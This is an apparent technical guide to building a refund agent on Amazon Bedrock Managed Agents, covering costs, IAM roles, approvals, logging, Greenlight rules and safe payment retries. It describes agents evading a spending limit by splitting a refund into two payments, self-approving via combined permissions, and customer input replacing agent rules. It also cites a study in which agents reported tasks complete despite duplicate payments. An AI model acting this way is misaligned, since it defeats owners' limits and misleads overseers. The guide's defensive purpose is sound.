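The Sol price comes from AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), which guaranteed it only until 21 November. If the old price of $5 and $30 has returned, the total with caching is $2,444. The Luna price comes from a software vendor's tool, Maxim AI's *us.openai.gpt-5.6-luna Cost Calculator*. Anthropic's models are similarly priced. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock* price page lists Claude Sonnet 5 at $3 and $15, so the same number of tokens would cost $3,675 a day without caching.

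With GPT-6 Astra, compute is less than 3% of the total even at $141, so it hardly matters whether the figure is $73, $91 or $141. With Luna, compute costs more than the cached model calls if a cached token costs a tenth of the normal rate. However, AWS's Marketplace listing, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Luna (Amazon Bedrock Edition)*, includes some cached-input entries at half the normal rate, which would raise Luna's total to about $187 and make the model calls cost slightly more than compute. It is also unclear whether Bedrock Managed Agents supports Luna.

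The estimate depends most on how the agent behaves. Reasoning models can produce long hidden reasoning that providers charge as output, and if each response used 600 output tokens instead of 300, Astra would cost $1,650 more a day. Longer jobs also cost more per session. Input for the 40-step refund job, at 1,330,000 tokens, would cost $14.63 on Astra without caching and about $2.57 with it, including the cache miss after the overnight wait. Both figures are small compared with the $720 refund, but $14.63 is a lot to spend on one routine complaint.

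Once a prompt to GPT-6 Astra exceeds 272,000 tokens, AWS doubles the input rate and raises the output rate by 50%. The refund agent would reach that length at about its 180th step. Automatic compaction may not start until the prompt is nearly four times that length, so an agent could run at the higher rates for a long time. Splitting the work into several sessions avoids the higher rates.

These numbers also affect the choice between a managed harness and a custom loop. Gallitelli argues that the cost of engineering time, at $150 to $250 an hour for a senior engineer, outweighs the cost of compute. Four weeks of work would cost $24,000 to $40,000, which equals six to nine months of the retailer's compute bill but only five to eight days of compute and tokens on Astra. If a custom loop cut the model bill by a tenth, for example by returning shorter tool results, it would recover that cost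 in about seven to eleven weeks, before maintenance. By the same reasoning, a managed harness would be worth paying for if it used tokens more efficiently than the team's own loop.

### Spending commitments and agents paid for only when used

Many large companies commit to spending a minimum amount with AWS over several years in exchange for discounts. When AWS launched the limited preview in April, it said use of the three OpenAI offerings would count towards those commitments. Gallitelli suggests that this could make OpenAI's models "free" against an existing budget, though this holds only to the extent that the company would otherwise have missed its minimum. If a company has committed to $10 million and is on course to spend $9.9 million, its first $100,000 of agent use costs nothing extra. The retailer with 10,000 daily sessions on Astra would spend that $100,000 in 19 days and pay in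 full after that.

The AWS spending commitment can still affect which service a company buys, because it makes purchasing simpler. Spending on the Claude Platform on AWS also counts toward the commitment, according to Anthropic. Money paid directly to OpenAI for the Agents API presumably doesn't, so a company far short of its commitment has a reason to prefer Bedrock even if the two services cost the same.

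Prices may also change a good deal before the product leaves preview. In *AWS, OpenAI Building AI Agents That Run For Years With ‘Elastic Pricing’* (Haranas, 2026), Matt Wood, the chief AI and technology officer of AWS, said that AWS and OpenAI were working on a new harness for fully managed agents. He expects agents to run for "hours, days, weeks, years", and many small, specialised agents to replace large general ones. He expects the smaller agents to have a very low marginal cost and customers to pay for them only when using them, but he gave no price or date.

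AgentCore's pricing already works partly this way. While the refund agent waits overnight for the manager, its microVM shuts down and the compute charges stop. Managed session storage is also free during its preview. Token prices have fallen quickly as well. On 30 July, AWS cut the price of Luna by 80% and that of the larger Terra model by 20% (*Amazon Bedrock announces up to 80% lower prices for OpenAI GPT‑5.6 models*, 2026). Compute rates for AgentCore Runtime rose over the same half-year.

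An agent that runs for years would still have to reread its history each time it resumes. If it has 200,000 tokens of context on GPT-6 Astra and the cache has expired, writing the cache again costs $2.75 each time. Resuming once an hour would cost about $24,000 a year, before the agent does any work. Keeping only 10,000 tokens of notes would reduce that to about $1,200 a year.

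## Setting up an agent and limiting what it can reach

Suppose the kettle shop starts selling coffee equipment and raises its refund limit to match. Its agent now reads a customer's order and proposes a refund. It pays refunds of up to $200 itself and waits for a person to decide on larger ones. One customer writes that a $140 coffee grinder arrived cracked, and another that a $340 espresso machine leaks. The agent should refund the grinder within minutes and hold the refund for the espresso machine until a manager decides.

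Without a user guide from AWS, the clearest outline of how to build such an agent on Bedrock Managed Agents is *Amazon’s OpenAI gambit signals a new phase in the cloud wars*, a news article reposted on diyhaven858.wasmer.app. In that outline, a developer sets skills, memory policies and tool access in a runtime layer, chooses the agent's computing environment, and communicates with the agent through an inference API. OpenAI's Agents API has much the same parts, so a developer can prepare most of the work using OpenAI's documentation for the agent's settings and AgentCore's for permissions, though some names will probably differ on Bedrock.

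### The steps in order

| Step | What to do | What can go wrong | How it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Get access | Check that the account and the developer's own IAM permissions cover the preview | A company-wide policy blocks the service | An access-denied error, or no such service in the console |
| 2. Choose a region and model | Pick the region first, then a model that the service supports there | Global routing sends requests to another country | No error, only the routing option in the settings |
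| 3. Write the instructions | Describe the job, the limit and what to do after a refusal | The agent promises a refund before anyone approves it | Emails dated earlier than the payments |
| 4. Create the IAM role | Grant only the actions the job needs | The developer may not hand the role to the service | An `iam:PassRole` error when creating the agent |
| 5. Connect tools and data | Offer a few narrow tools | The order lookup fails and the agent uses the price in the complaint | Refunds that don't match the orders |
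| 6. Set memory and retention | Decide what to keep, where and for how long | One customer's details reach another customer's session | A reply with an address that isn't on the order |
| 7. Add approval points | Store each approval outside the conversation | The agent takes a chat message for an approval | Payments above $200 with no approval number |
| 8. Turn on logs | Do this before the first session | Nobody can match the records of different systems | Payments with no session identifier |
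| 9. Start a session | Use a payment tool that records requests but pays nobody | The session starts without one of its tools | The agent reports that it can't look up orders |

Even in a public preview, an administrator has to give the developer permission to use the service. OpenAI announced joint engineering support with AWS on 1 December. Customers who qualify could use this support to get answers that a guide would normally provide.

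The managed service may not run in every region where AgentCore does. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore expands to two new regions* (AWS, 2026) lists the AgentCore features available in the new regions, Northern California and Hyderabad, and Bedrock Managed Agents is not among them. The shop needs the managed service, the model and any extra AgentCore features in the same region. The choice of model can also determine where the data goes. In July, Amazon (2026) advertised in-region data processing for the three GPT-5.6 models, but a customer in Frankfurt can reach GPT-6 Astra only through global routing. A German shop might be better off with a GPT-5.6 model, if the managed service supports it.

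The instructions for the refund agent can be short:

> Look up the order before you propose anything, and take the price from the order, not from the customer's message. You may pay refunds of up to $200 per order. For anything above that, submit a proposal and stop until you receive an approval number. If the payment tool rejects a request, report the rejection and don't try another amount. Tell the customer about a refund only after the payment tool has confirmed it.

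Without the words "per order" and the sentence about refusals, a model with a $200 limit might easily make the mistake of issuing a $340 refund as two payments of $170.

### The agent's role and its permissions

AWS's *IAM Permissions for AgentCore Runtime* separates the permissions a person needs to create an agent from those the agent needs to run. The agent's permissions belong to its execution role, which doesn't need the right to create other agents. A developer can create the refund agent without having permission to issue refunds.

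The developer needs the `iam:PassRole` permission to hand the execution role to the service. Without this check, someone with few rights could create an agent, give it an administrator's role and use it to do things they couldn't do themselves. According to AWS's documentation, its ready-made `BedrockAgentCoreFullAccess` policy lets developers pass only roles whose names contain `BedrockAgentCore`. Under this policy, a developer could pass a role called `RefundAgent-BedrockAgentCore` but not one called `refund-agent`, even if both had the right permissions. The managed service may use another naming rule, but a `PassRole` error is a good reason to check the role's name before changing its permissions.

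The same policy also allows `GetWorkloadAccessTokenForUserId`, a convenient but more dangerous operation. AgentCore uses it to issue an agent a token, a temporary pass that identifies the agent and the user it is working for. The calling program supplies the user's identifier, and AgentCore doesn't check it with the company's sign-in system. AWS considers this suitable for development. In production, a bug that swaps two identifiers could give the agent access to the wrong customer's orders, and no error would appear because the token would be valid. AWS instead recommends custom policies with `GetWorkloadAccessTokenForJWT`, which checks the signature, issuer and expiry date of a signed token from the sign-in system.

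Written out in words, the refund agent may:

- read one order at a time, and only orders placed by the customer whose complaint opened the session
- read the refund policy
- submit a refund proposal with an order number, an amount and a reason
- ask the payment tool to pay a proposal
- send an email to the address on the order
- call one named model on Bedrock

It may not:

- change an order or export the order table
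- read the payment provider's key or contact the provider directly
- create or edit an approval, or change the limit
- change its own role or take on another one
- switch off or delete logs

IAM can enforce only part of this. It controls whether an identity may perform an action on a resource, so it can allow or block the agent's calls to the payment tool. It does not check the amount in the request, so the role cannot enforce the $200 limit. The payment tool has to check the amount itself, and the order tool has to check that the order belongs to the right customer.

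The refund agent doesn't need a shell or a file system, so a developer using the Agents API could set its environment to `none`, an option OpenAI documents. The agent could then reach only what its tools can reach. AWS has not said whether customers of the managed service can do the same. If they can't, the shop should restrict the machine's network access to the services the job needs.

### Why the payment tool has to enforce the limit

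*Agents at the center* (Albertson, 2026) quotes Neha Rungta, a director of applied science at AWS, who said at re:Invent, "An agent should pick its plan, but definitely not its permissions." The $200 limit is a permission, and if it exists only in the instructions, the model in effect decides each time whether to follow it.

Suppose the model follows that instruction 99.9% of the time, and the shop receives 50 refund requests above $200 a week. Over a year, the shop would receive 2,600 such requests and make an average of 2.6 unauthorised payments. Testing beforehand would probably miss the problem, because the model would handle 100 such requests without a violation about nine times out of ten.

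A limit in the payment tool is also quicker to change than one in the agent's instructions. If the shop discovers fraud and cuts the limit to $100, the tool applies the new limit to every session at once, while sessions already running may keep their old instructions.

A company can also place a rule between the agent and its tools. AWS has offered this since Amazon's *Latest AgentCore innovations help customers build, deploy, and scale production-ready AI agents* (2025), which introduced Policy in AgentCore, a component that blocks unauthorised actions from outside the agent's code. Its controls are deterministic, so the same request under the same conditions always gets the same answer. A rule that reads the amount would stop a request for $340. It would miss some other mistakes, though, if it looks at only one request at a time:

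| What the agent requests | Instructions | IAM role | Rule on the amount in one request | Payment tool with access to the orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $340 for the espresso machine, without approval | Usually prevent it | Allows it | Blocks it | Blocks it |
| $170 for the espresso machine, twice | Usually prevent it | Allows both | Allows both | Blocks the second |
| $190 for the $140 grinder | Usually prevent it | Allows it | Allows it | Blocks it |

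The payment tool does better because it can consult the shop's records. Before it pays anything, it should:

1. Lock the order, so that two sessions can't each pay $170 at the same moment.
2. Read the price and any earlier refunds from the shop's database, ignoring whatever price the agent supplied.
3. Refuse if the refunds on this order would add up to more than the customer paid.
4. Require an approval number if they would add up to more than $200, and check that a manager created it for this order and this amount, that it hasn't expired and that nobody has used it before.
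5. Refuse if the day's refunds would exceed a fixed total.

The daily total limits the damage from errors nobody thought of. An agent that wrongly refunds $200 on each of 500 orders stays within the per-refund limit but costs the shop $100,000. If the shop normally pays about $2,000 a day and sets the total at $3,000, the tool stops after 15 such refunds and someone has to check what happened.

These checks don't run if the agent can bypass the payment tool. A script on the agent's machine could send a refund request directly to the payment provider if it had the provider's key. The key should stay in the payment tool, so that the agent can use it only by asking the tool for a refund.

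The shop should still put the limit in the instructions. Otherwise the agent would keep requesting $340, receive refusals and use tokens working out why. It might also tell the customer that the money is coming.

### Tools, memory and approvals

Five tools are enough for this agent: they look up an order, read the refund policy, propose a refund, pay it and send an email. Each tool should do only one of these things. A general tool that runs any database query would be quicker to write, but the shop would have to anticipate every query the model might generate.

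In OpenAI's version, credentials stay in vaults, separate from the agent's saved settings, so a colleague who copies the settings doesn't also get the keys. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Documentation* describes AgentCore Identity as the component that secures credentials and gives agents access to AWS and outside services. Its tutorials cover inbound authentication, which establishes who may call the agent, and outbound authentication, which the agent uses to prove its identity to other systems. If a developer pasted a key into the instructions instead, it would be in every prompt, in the session history and possibly in the logs.

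Tools need to return clear error messages. If the order service is down and the lookup returns an empty result, the agent may treat the order as having no recorded price and use the amount in the customer's message. An error that reads "Order service unavailable, do not estimate the price" makes this less likely.

The shop can start without long-term memory. The agent needs its session history to finish a refund, but it doesn't need to remember one customer when it deals with the next. If the shop later wants long-term memory, it could allow facts about products and couriers, such as "this espresso machine often leaks at the water tank", and exclude names, addresses and approvals. This would keep memories from revealing a customer's address, though a false memory about a product could still mislead the agent.

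Retention is harder because copies of the same complaint collect in several places. A customer who asks the shop to delete their data may have left traces in the session history, long-term memory, files, logs and the shop's own database. AWS has not published how long Bedrock Managed Agents keeps session histories or whether the shop can set the period. If the managed service uses Bedrock's Responses API, Bedrock may also hold stored responses, which it keeps for 30 days by default. The shop may have to keep the payment record for years for its accounts, but not the complaint, so it should store them separately to be able to delete the complaint and keep the payment record.

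For the espresso machine, the agent submits a proposal for $340. The manager opens a page in the shop's own system, which the agent has no permission to use, and sees the order, the customer's original message and the photographs alongside the agent's reason. With only the agent's summary, the manager could judge whether it sounds sensible but not whether it is true. If the manager approves, the system creates an approval number and the shop's application sends it to the waiting session. The payment tool looks up the number, so one invented by the model won't work.

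This is safer than letting the manager write "yes, go ahead" in the conversation. If the session covers two machines, the model has to work out which one the manager meant. The customer could also write "the manager has approved this", and the payment tool has no way to verify a chat message.

AWS says AgentCore harness customers can build this kind of approval with Step Functions. It has not announced a similar integration for Bedrock Managed Agents, but the shop could have a workflow wait for the manager to approve and then send the approval number to the session.

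The limit also determines how much work the manager has. Wheatley (2026) writes in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* that many users think human review defeats the purpose of automation because the agents are constantly waiting. If 100 customers a week ask for refunds and 12 want more than $200, the manager has two or three decisions a day and can look at each one properly. At the old limit of $50, the manager might have 70 a week, and people who approve that many requests tend to stop reading them.

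### Logs and the first session

The shop needs at least three records for the refund job, although according to the news article about the three layers, CloudTrail covers what the agents do. CloudTrail can show which identity called which AWS service. The session history contains the model's requests and the results. The payment tool's log shows how much money went to whom, which CloudTrail can't show if the payment provider is outside AWS.

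These records are useful together only if they share an identifier. The payment tool should reject any request without a session identifier and store that identifier with the order number, the approval number and the provider's receipt. An auditor can then start from a $340 payment and find the complaint, the proposal and the manager who approved it.

Logs can also hold a second copy of the personal data the shop tried to protect. Bedrock's guardrails, which filter a model's inputs and outputs, can mask names and card numbers in a response while the original text still reaches the logs. The shop should limit who can read the logs and set a date for deleting them.

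In OpenAI's Agents API, creating the agent and starting its first session takes two calls. The Bedrock version may look different:

```python
agent = client.beta.agents.create(
    model="gpt-6-astra",
    instructions=refund_instructions,
    tools=refund_tools,
)

session = client.beta.agents.sessions.create(
    agent_id=agent.id,
    input="Order 48213: my coffee grinder arrived cracked.",
    environment={"type": "none"},
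)
```

For the grinder, the logs should show an order lookup, a proposal for $140, a payment request and an email, in that order. A second session, for the espresso machine, should stop after the proposal.

A developer can override the saved settings when starting a session. According to OpenAI, a list supplied this way replaces the saved list instead of merging with it, so a developer who supplies only a new gift card tool removes the other five tools for that session. The agent then responds that it can't look up orders, which is confusing because the saved agent still has the order lookup tool.

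The override also affects security, because anyone who can start a session this way can give it new instructions. A web page that passes a customer's input directly into this call could let the customer replace the refund rules. The shop's application should accept only the complaint from the web page and fill in everything else itself.

### Acting as itself or for a user

In April, Stratechery asked Altman and Garman how permissions should work when agents become something like colleagues. Altman wondered whether an employee's agent should use the employee's account or have a separate one, so that the service can tell which of them is acting. He suspected the answer might be in between, with the agent logging in as the employee but marking itself as an agent. "We don't even have a primitive to think about that," he said.

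For example, Maria, a clerk at the shop, may refund up to $100, and the agent may refund up to $200. Maria asks the agent to refund the $140 grinder.

| How the agent acts | Can it pay $140? | What the audit record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Under its own account | Yes, because its own limit is $200 | "Refund agent paid $140" |
| As Maria, without a mark | No, because Maria's limit is $100 | Nothing, or "Maria tried to pay $140" |
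| As Maria's marked delegate | No, because the lower of the two limits applies | "Refund agent, for Maria, tried to pay $140" |

If the agent uses its own account, Maria can use it to do something she isn't allowed to do herself. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. The shop may accept this because the agent checks the order and the policy first, but it should decide that deliberately. The audit record is also incomplete unless the shop adds who made the request.

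Using Maria's account without marking the agent's actions is the worst of the three options for an audit. If the agent refunds 30 wrong orders overnight, the refunds will be recorded under Maria's name. The agent can also reach everything else Maria can, such as her email.

A marked delegate produces the best record, and it matches AWS's stated principle for its new identity tools that an agent should have "no more access than the person it's working for". But it is awkward for long jobs, because Maria's sign-in may expire before the manager replies the next morning, or she may change departments while the agent waits. It also doesn't suit the many complaints that arrive through the website at night, when the agent isn't working for any employee.

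AWS gives each Bedrock Managed Agent its own AWS identity and defined permissions, which corresponds to the first row. AgentCore's token operations can produce a token that identifies both the agent and a verified user, which is close to the primitive Altman found missing. AWS has not said whether the managed service uses these operations.

Giving the refund agent its own account is the practical choice. The shop's application can attach Maria's verified identity to each request, and the payment tool can log it and apply her limit when she makes the request. When the manager approves the espresso machine refund, the agent still pays under its own account, not the manager's, and the approval number shows who authorised the amount.

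### Does customer data stay inside AWS?

On the product page, AWS writes that the agent runtime and model inference "remain inside AWS". A Salesforce executive quoted on the same page goes further and says that "data never leaves AWS". AWS's statement is probably accurate for the two parts it names, but a refund job has other parts:

| Part | Where the data goes | What the shop should check |
|---|---|---|
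| Model inference | Bedrock, inside AWS | Which regions the routing covers |
| Agent compute | AgentCore by default, inside AWS | Which outside addresses the machine can contact |
| Session history and memory | Apparently inside AWS, since the managed runtime handles memory | The region, the retention period and who can read them |
| Outside tools | To whichever company runs the tool | What each tool sends |
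| Logs | Inside AWS, unless the customer exports them | Who can read them and where copies go |

Emailing the customer sends data out of AWS, and so does issuing the refund if the payment provider runs elsewhere. AWS can't prevent this without making the agent useless, but the shop can limit what each tool sends. For example, the payment provider needs the original transaction number and the amount, but not the customer's complaint.

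Data that stays inside AWS can still leave its country of origin, because global routing can send a complaint written in Munich to a model on another continent.

In the Stratechery interview, Garman said more loosely that "the whole thing kind of stays within your VPC", meaning the virtual private cloud, a customer's own isolated network on AWS. The models run on Bedrock's machines, not in each customer's network. AWS PrivateLink can connect the two without using the public internet, and in April AWS listed it among the controls available for OpenAI's models on Bedrock, along with encryption and CloudTrail. A bank's security team should ask for the managed service's network diagram instead of relying on Garman's description.

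When the interviewer asked what exactly OpenAI sees, Garman replied that the data was protected inside the Bedrock environment and didn't mention OpenAI. The written terms are a little clearer, at least for the models. For GPT-6 Astra on Bedrock, Amazon says that it doesn't use customers' inference data for model training and that customers don't have to opt into sharing data with OpenAI. For two specialised security models, it says that nobody can access prompts or outputs. AWS also says that no human has any access to the machines that run OpenAI's models, according to diyhaven858.wasmer.app. For Codex on Bedrock, OpenAI wrote in April that Amazon Bedrock processes all customer data.

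Together, these statements suggest that OpenAI does not routinely see the prompts of an agent on Bedrock. But they come from the sellers, and most concern a model or Codex, not Bedrock Managed Agents. An agent service also stores a history, which a plain model call may not, and AWS hasn't published an equivalent promise for that history. Garman said AWS would pass a bug to OpenAI when it needs help, but it is unclear what happens then. An engineer may want to see the session that failed, so the shop should ask whether AWS would request permission before sharing it.

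Developers can also send data to OpenAI without meaning to. A team may well build its prototype on the Agents API before moving to Bedrock, because the Agents API has better documentation. OpenAI keeps the session history from the Agents API, so the prototype should use invented orders and customers.

### IAM for Agents and Greenlight

AWS announced several controls for agents at re:Invent on 1 December. None of the announcements or news coverage confirms that the controls work with Bedrock Managed Agents.

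IAM for Agents gives every agent and subagent a verifiable identity with its own credentials, according to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026), which relies partly on IT Pro's coverage of the keynote. It isn't clear how these identities relate to the IAM roles companies already have. AWS already promises an identity for each agent in Bedrock Managed Agents, so the main change there could be separate identities for subagents. If the refund agent delegated research on a complaint to a subagent, a separate identity could let the subagent read orders but not request payments, whereas a shared identity would let it do both.

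A new identity doesn't make a broad role any safer, because an agent running under that role can still reach everything the role can, as KBY Technologies points out. The company suggests that administrators find out which role each Bedrock workload uses and which roles several workloads share. They can do this now without waiting for documentation.

AWS Greenlight, which is in preview, is more relevant to the $200 limit. A company writes rules in plain language, and Greenlight turns them into deterministic rules. According to *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026), it can also draft rules from procedures, security standards and records of past agent actions. Once the company approves the rules, Greenlight enforces them outside the agent, which can neither see nor change them, and blocks forbidden actions before they run.

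Greenlight checks the rules with automated reasoning, which uses mathematical logic to prove that a statement holds in every case. It is designed to find permissions that together allow an unintended action. Suppose one rule lets the agent pay any amount that has an approval, and another lets it update refund records. If the shop stores approvals in those records, the agent could approve its own payment for the espresso machine and then make it. Each rule looks reasonable alone, and ordinary tests could easily miss the combination.

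In the keynote, Garman justified the product by calculating that an error rate of 0.1% over 1,000 loops leaves a success rate of about 35%, according to *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents* (Mzekandaba, 2026). The correct figure is closer to 37%, since 0.999^1000 is about 0.368. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that any one of them ruins the job. For a job of 40 steps, such as the twelve kettle refunds, the same error rate gives a 96% success rate.

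Greenlight can improve those odds only for errors that break a rule. An agent that misreads a photograph and refunds $140 for an undamaged grinder has broken no rule, and neither has one that makes two payments of $170 when the rule covers only single payments. A proof applies to the rule as written and doesn't show whether it is the right rule or whether every request passes through it. Wheatley is therefore too optimistic in writing that companies will have to test each rule only once because a proof covers every situation.

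Greenlight enforces its rules through AgentCore Gateway or a product called Strands Box. The main uncertainty for Bedrock Managed Agents is whether requests pass through either one. Strands Box probably won't help, since its name suggests it belongs with AWS's Strands framework and the managed service uses the Codex harness. AgentCore Gateway is more promising. If the shop offers its payment tool through the gateway and the managed agent can call it there, Greenlight should be able to block a payment. Greenlight would not cover shell commands on the agent's machine, or a function tool that sends requests straight to the shop's application.

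Some product descriptions make the fit look closer than it is. Millward reports that developers can use Greenlight from Codex, but this concerns the coding agent on a developer's computer. It doesn't establish that Greenlight governs a hosted agent with the Codex harness. Amazon's April launch text said that AgentCore and Bedrock Managed Agents "will provide" authorisation policy enforcement as customers expand. The current product page says customers can use AgentCore's authorisation features but doesn't explain how to connect them.

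Amazon Bedrock Gateway, also announced on 1 December, is a different product from AgentCore Gateway. It lets a company set a spending limit in dollars for each user, group or IAM role, and blocks requests before they reach a model once the limit is used up. For now, only admitted customers can use it. If it works with managed agents, the shop should set the limit well above a normal day's use, because an agent could otherwise run out of budget after paying a refund but before emailing the customer to explain it.

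To check Greenlight, the shop can connect the test version of its payment tool through AgentCore Gateway, add a rule that forbids all payments, and send in the complaint about the grinder. If the tool still receives a request for $140, the rule isn't blocking payments on that route.

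## Testing a long-running agent and recovering from failures

The twelve-kettle job takes 40 steps, and a mistake in any of them can leave a customer with two refunds or none. An agent that nearly always gets a single step right can still fail the whole job quite often. Saved state helps the agent continue after an interruption, but it also preserves earlier mistakes and doesn't include what happened elsewhere during the interruption.

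### Small error rates over many steps

If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the chance that all 40 succeed is:

0.99^40 = 0.669

So about one in three 40-step jobs contains a mistake. At 80 steps, only 45% of jobs finish without one. To finish 99% of its 40-step jobs without a mistake, the agent could make only about one error in 4,000 steps.

Retries help a great deal in theory. If the agent can repeat each failed step once, a step fails only when both attempts fail, which happens 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of the time. The chance of completing the job rises to:

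0.9999^40 = 0.996

This calculation assumes that errors are independent, that the agent or its software detects every error, and that repeating a step does no harm. The refund job can violate all three assumptions.

A misread order is harder to notice than a timeout because it looks like a success. If the software catches only half of the errors, one retry per step raises the job's success rate to 82%, compared with 99.6% if it catches all of them. Errors are also often related. An agent that misunderstands the refund policy at step 13 will probably misunderstand it again on a retry, because it reads almost the same prompt. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes a related problem called self-conditioning, in which a model becomes more likely to make mistakes after reading its own earlier ones. The effect appeared in simulated household tasks, web shopping and general assistant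 work.

Long histories make agents less reliable even without an early mistake. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, cites a 2025 study in which web agents completed 40% to 50% of short tasks but less than 10% of the same tasks inside a longer history. The information they needed was still in the context window. The review also cites a study in which coding agents in long conversations reread files and repeated tool calls that had already failed. Models have improved a lot since 2025, so current ones would probably score higher, but both kinds of failure are easy to test for.

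The number of steps alone doesn't predict where an agent will fail. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) notes that agents controlling a body may break down after a few actions, while web agents can handle a similar number. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, surveyed 1,547 papers on long tasks and still list as an open question whether any general theory can predict reliability. The 67% is therefore a warning about the size of the problem, and the shop has to measure its own agent.

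Giving the model fewer steps improves the chance of success. Once the manager has approved the twelve refunds, ordinary code can issue them and send the emails, which leaves the model with 16 steps and raises that chance from 67% to 85%. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) instead splits a task into the smallest possible pieces. If the right answer to each piece is more likely than any particular wrong one, software can ask the model several times and take the most common answer. The shop could do this when the model judges whether a photograph shows a cracked grinder, but not when it issues a payment, because repeating a payment could send the money twice.

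### How a resumed agent pays twice

*Idempotency*, a guide from the payments company Square, warns that a sender who doesn't receive confirmation of a successful payment may repeat the payment.

Saved state doesn't prevent this. Suppose the payment provider issues the fifth kettle refund at step 20, but the confirmation gets lost and the agent's machine stops. When the agent resumes, its history correctly shows that it requested a $60 refund and received no result. AWS promises "checkpointing and recovery capabilities" after interruptions in its *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore (Preview) FAQs*, written for the 2025 preview. But restoring a checkpoint doesn't reverse a refund that has already been issued. If the last checkpoint dates from before step 20, the restored history won't include the first refund request.

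The payment tool's check for earlier refunds can also miss the problem. It reads the shop's database, and if the tool records a refund there only after the provider confirms it, the database has no record of a refund for this order. Some providers would reject a second full refund, but two $60 refunds on an order for three kettles look legitimate.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measured how often agents make this kind of mistake. Li, a researcher at Microsoft, built six simulated services, including billing, email and support tickets, and deliberately made requests fail. Li ran nine models through 25,930 test episodes, some of them in commercial harnesses, and kept a hidden record of what each service had done. In the main comparison, only billing and one social network accepted idempotency keys, which are unique references that stop a service from carrying out the same request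 twice. Li then repeated the tests with keys available for every action that would otherwise be unsafe to repeat.

| What went wrong | Episodes with a duplicate, few keys | Episodes with a duplicate, keys available everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| The action succeeded, but the confirmation got lost | 9% | 4% |
| The action succeeded, but the service returned an error | 21% | 6% |
| The request timed out and took effect later | 61% | 9% |
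| Half of a batch went through | 25% | 0% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% | 7% |

These figures combine results from four models, one of them fairly weak. The six strongest models in the study almost never repeated an action after a lost confirmation (0.5%), because they looked up the result before trying again. But they still produced duplicates in 56% of episodes where the request took effect late.

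Looking first fails in that case because the agent can't tell a delayed payment from one that never went through. Suppose the agent always completes a payment within T seconds of a timeout if the original request never went through, and the provider's records lag by λ seconds. If the original payment goes through after more than T + λ seconds, the agent sees the same empty records as if it had never gone through. It sends the payment again, and the customer receives the money twice. Li proved that this holds for any policy based only on looking. Better reasoning can't solve the problem, because the information doesn't exist yet when the agent has to decide.

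Waiting solves the problem only if the provider guarantees a maximum delay. When every late request took 90 seconds, waiting two minutes before checking gave the right result in 99% of episodes. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour gave the right result in 84%, and the average episode took 50 minutes. When keys were available everywhere, agents got the right result in 92% of episodes, in under a minute.

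Li also tested Codex CLI, the version of Codex that developers run from a command line, which makes the study directly relevant to Bedrock Managed Agents. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex CLI produced duplicates in 36% of the episodes with these faults, compared with 35% for a minimal loop running the same model. With keys available everywhere, both rates fell to 0%. AWS uses a customised harness, so its figures could differ, but a shop shouldn't expect the Codex harness to protect it from duplicate payments.

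Li caused all these faults on purpose, so the percentages don't show how often such faults happen in practice. If one payment request in 1,000 timed out and took effect late, a shop paying 5,000 refunds a year would face about five such cases, and two or three would end in a duplicate at the 56% rate. The agent might not tell the shop about them, since it reported the task as completed in 90% of the episodes with a duplicate.

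### Retrying a payment safely

The remedy combines a key with a check of the payment provider's records:

1. Before the first attempt, the payment tool creates a unique key for this refund and saves it in the shop's database with the order number, the amount and the status "started".
2. The tool sends the request to the provider with the key attached.
3. If the provider confirms the payment, the tool saves the receipt and changes the status to "paid".
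4. If no confirmation arrives, the tool changes the status to "unknown" and asks the provider whether it has a refund for this transaction.
5. If the provider has one, the tool records it as paid. Otherwise the tool sends the original request again, with the same key and the same amount.
6. If the status is still unknown after a fixed number of attempts, the tool stops and a member of staff contacts the provider.

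Until someone settles an "unknown" refund, the tool should count it as paid when it checks the order total and the daily limit. The shop may then refuse a legitimate refund for an hour, but correcting that is easier than getting money back from a customer.

AWS's *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent* gives the same advice about keys for any operation that changes data. The service should answer a repeated request with the original response, but the key has to stay the same. In Li's tests, none of the 432 late-request retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate. Most of the retries whose first attempt had no key caused duplicates, as did both retries in which the agent made up a new key.

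This is why the payment tool should create and store the key itself and never ask the model for it. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) shows how easily a cheaper model can choose the wrong key. It gave GPT-5.6 models a timed-out request, its valid key and a second, useless key. Luna, the model a shop is most likely to choose to save money, reused the valid key in only 10 of 40 decisions when the useless key was labelled "Candidate recovery key", but got 39 of 40 right when it was labelled "Alternative key string". The two larger models, Sol and Terra, made no mistakes. The tests covered only four software tasks and switched off the models' reasoning, so a refund agent on Luna might do better.

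Developers can run into several other problems with keys:

- AWS offers a code library for tools that run on Lambda, its service for small functions. By default, AWS builds the key from a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, of the whole request or of selected fields. If the request includes the agent's reason for the refund and the model words it differently the second time, the fingerprint changes and the protection is gone. The shop should select fixed fields, such as the order and proposal numbers.
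- Keys expire. Stripe, another payments company, may delete them once they are 24 hours old, and then treats a reused key as a new request. If the agent stops on Friday evening and resumes on Monday, the key may no longer protect the payment. The shop needs its own permanent record, and a person should settle any case that the provider's records leave unclear.
- General networking software often retries failed requests without involving the model. In Li's tests, such hidden retries cut the share of jobs done exactly once from 72% to 50%. The developer should switch them off for any action that doesn't carry a key.

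The Agentic AI Foundation's *Deploying MCP 2026-07-28 Servers on AWS* includes a working example of this approach. The example's tools store each response under a hash of the owner, the tool and the key, along with a fingerprint of the input. A repeated key returns the saved response if the input is the same, and an error if it has changed. After a database timeout, the code rereads the stored record to determine whether to retry. The example only opens and reads datasets, and its records expire. The shop could use the same method for refunds but would need to keep the records longer.

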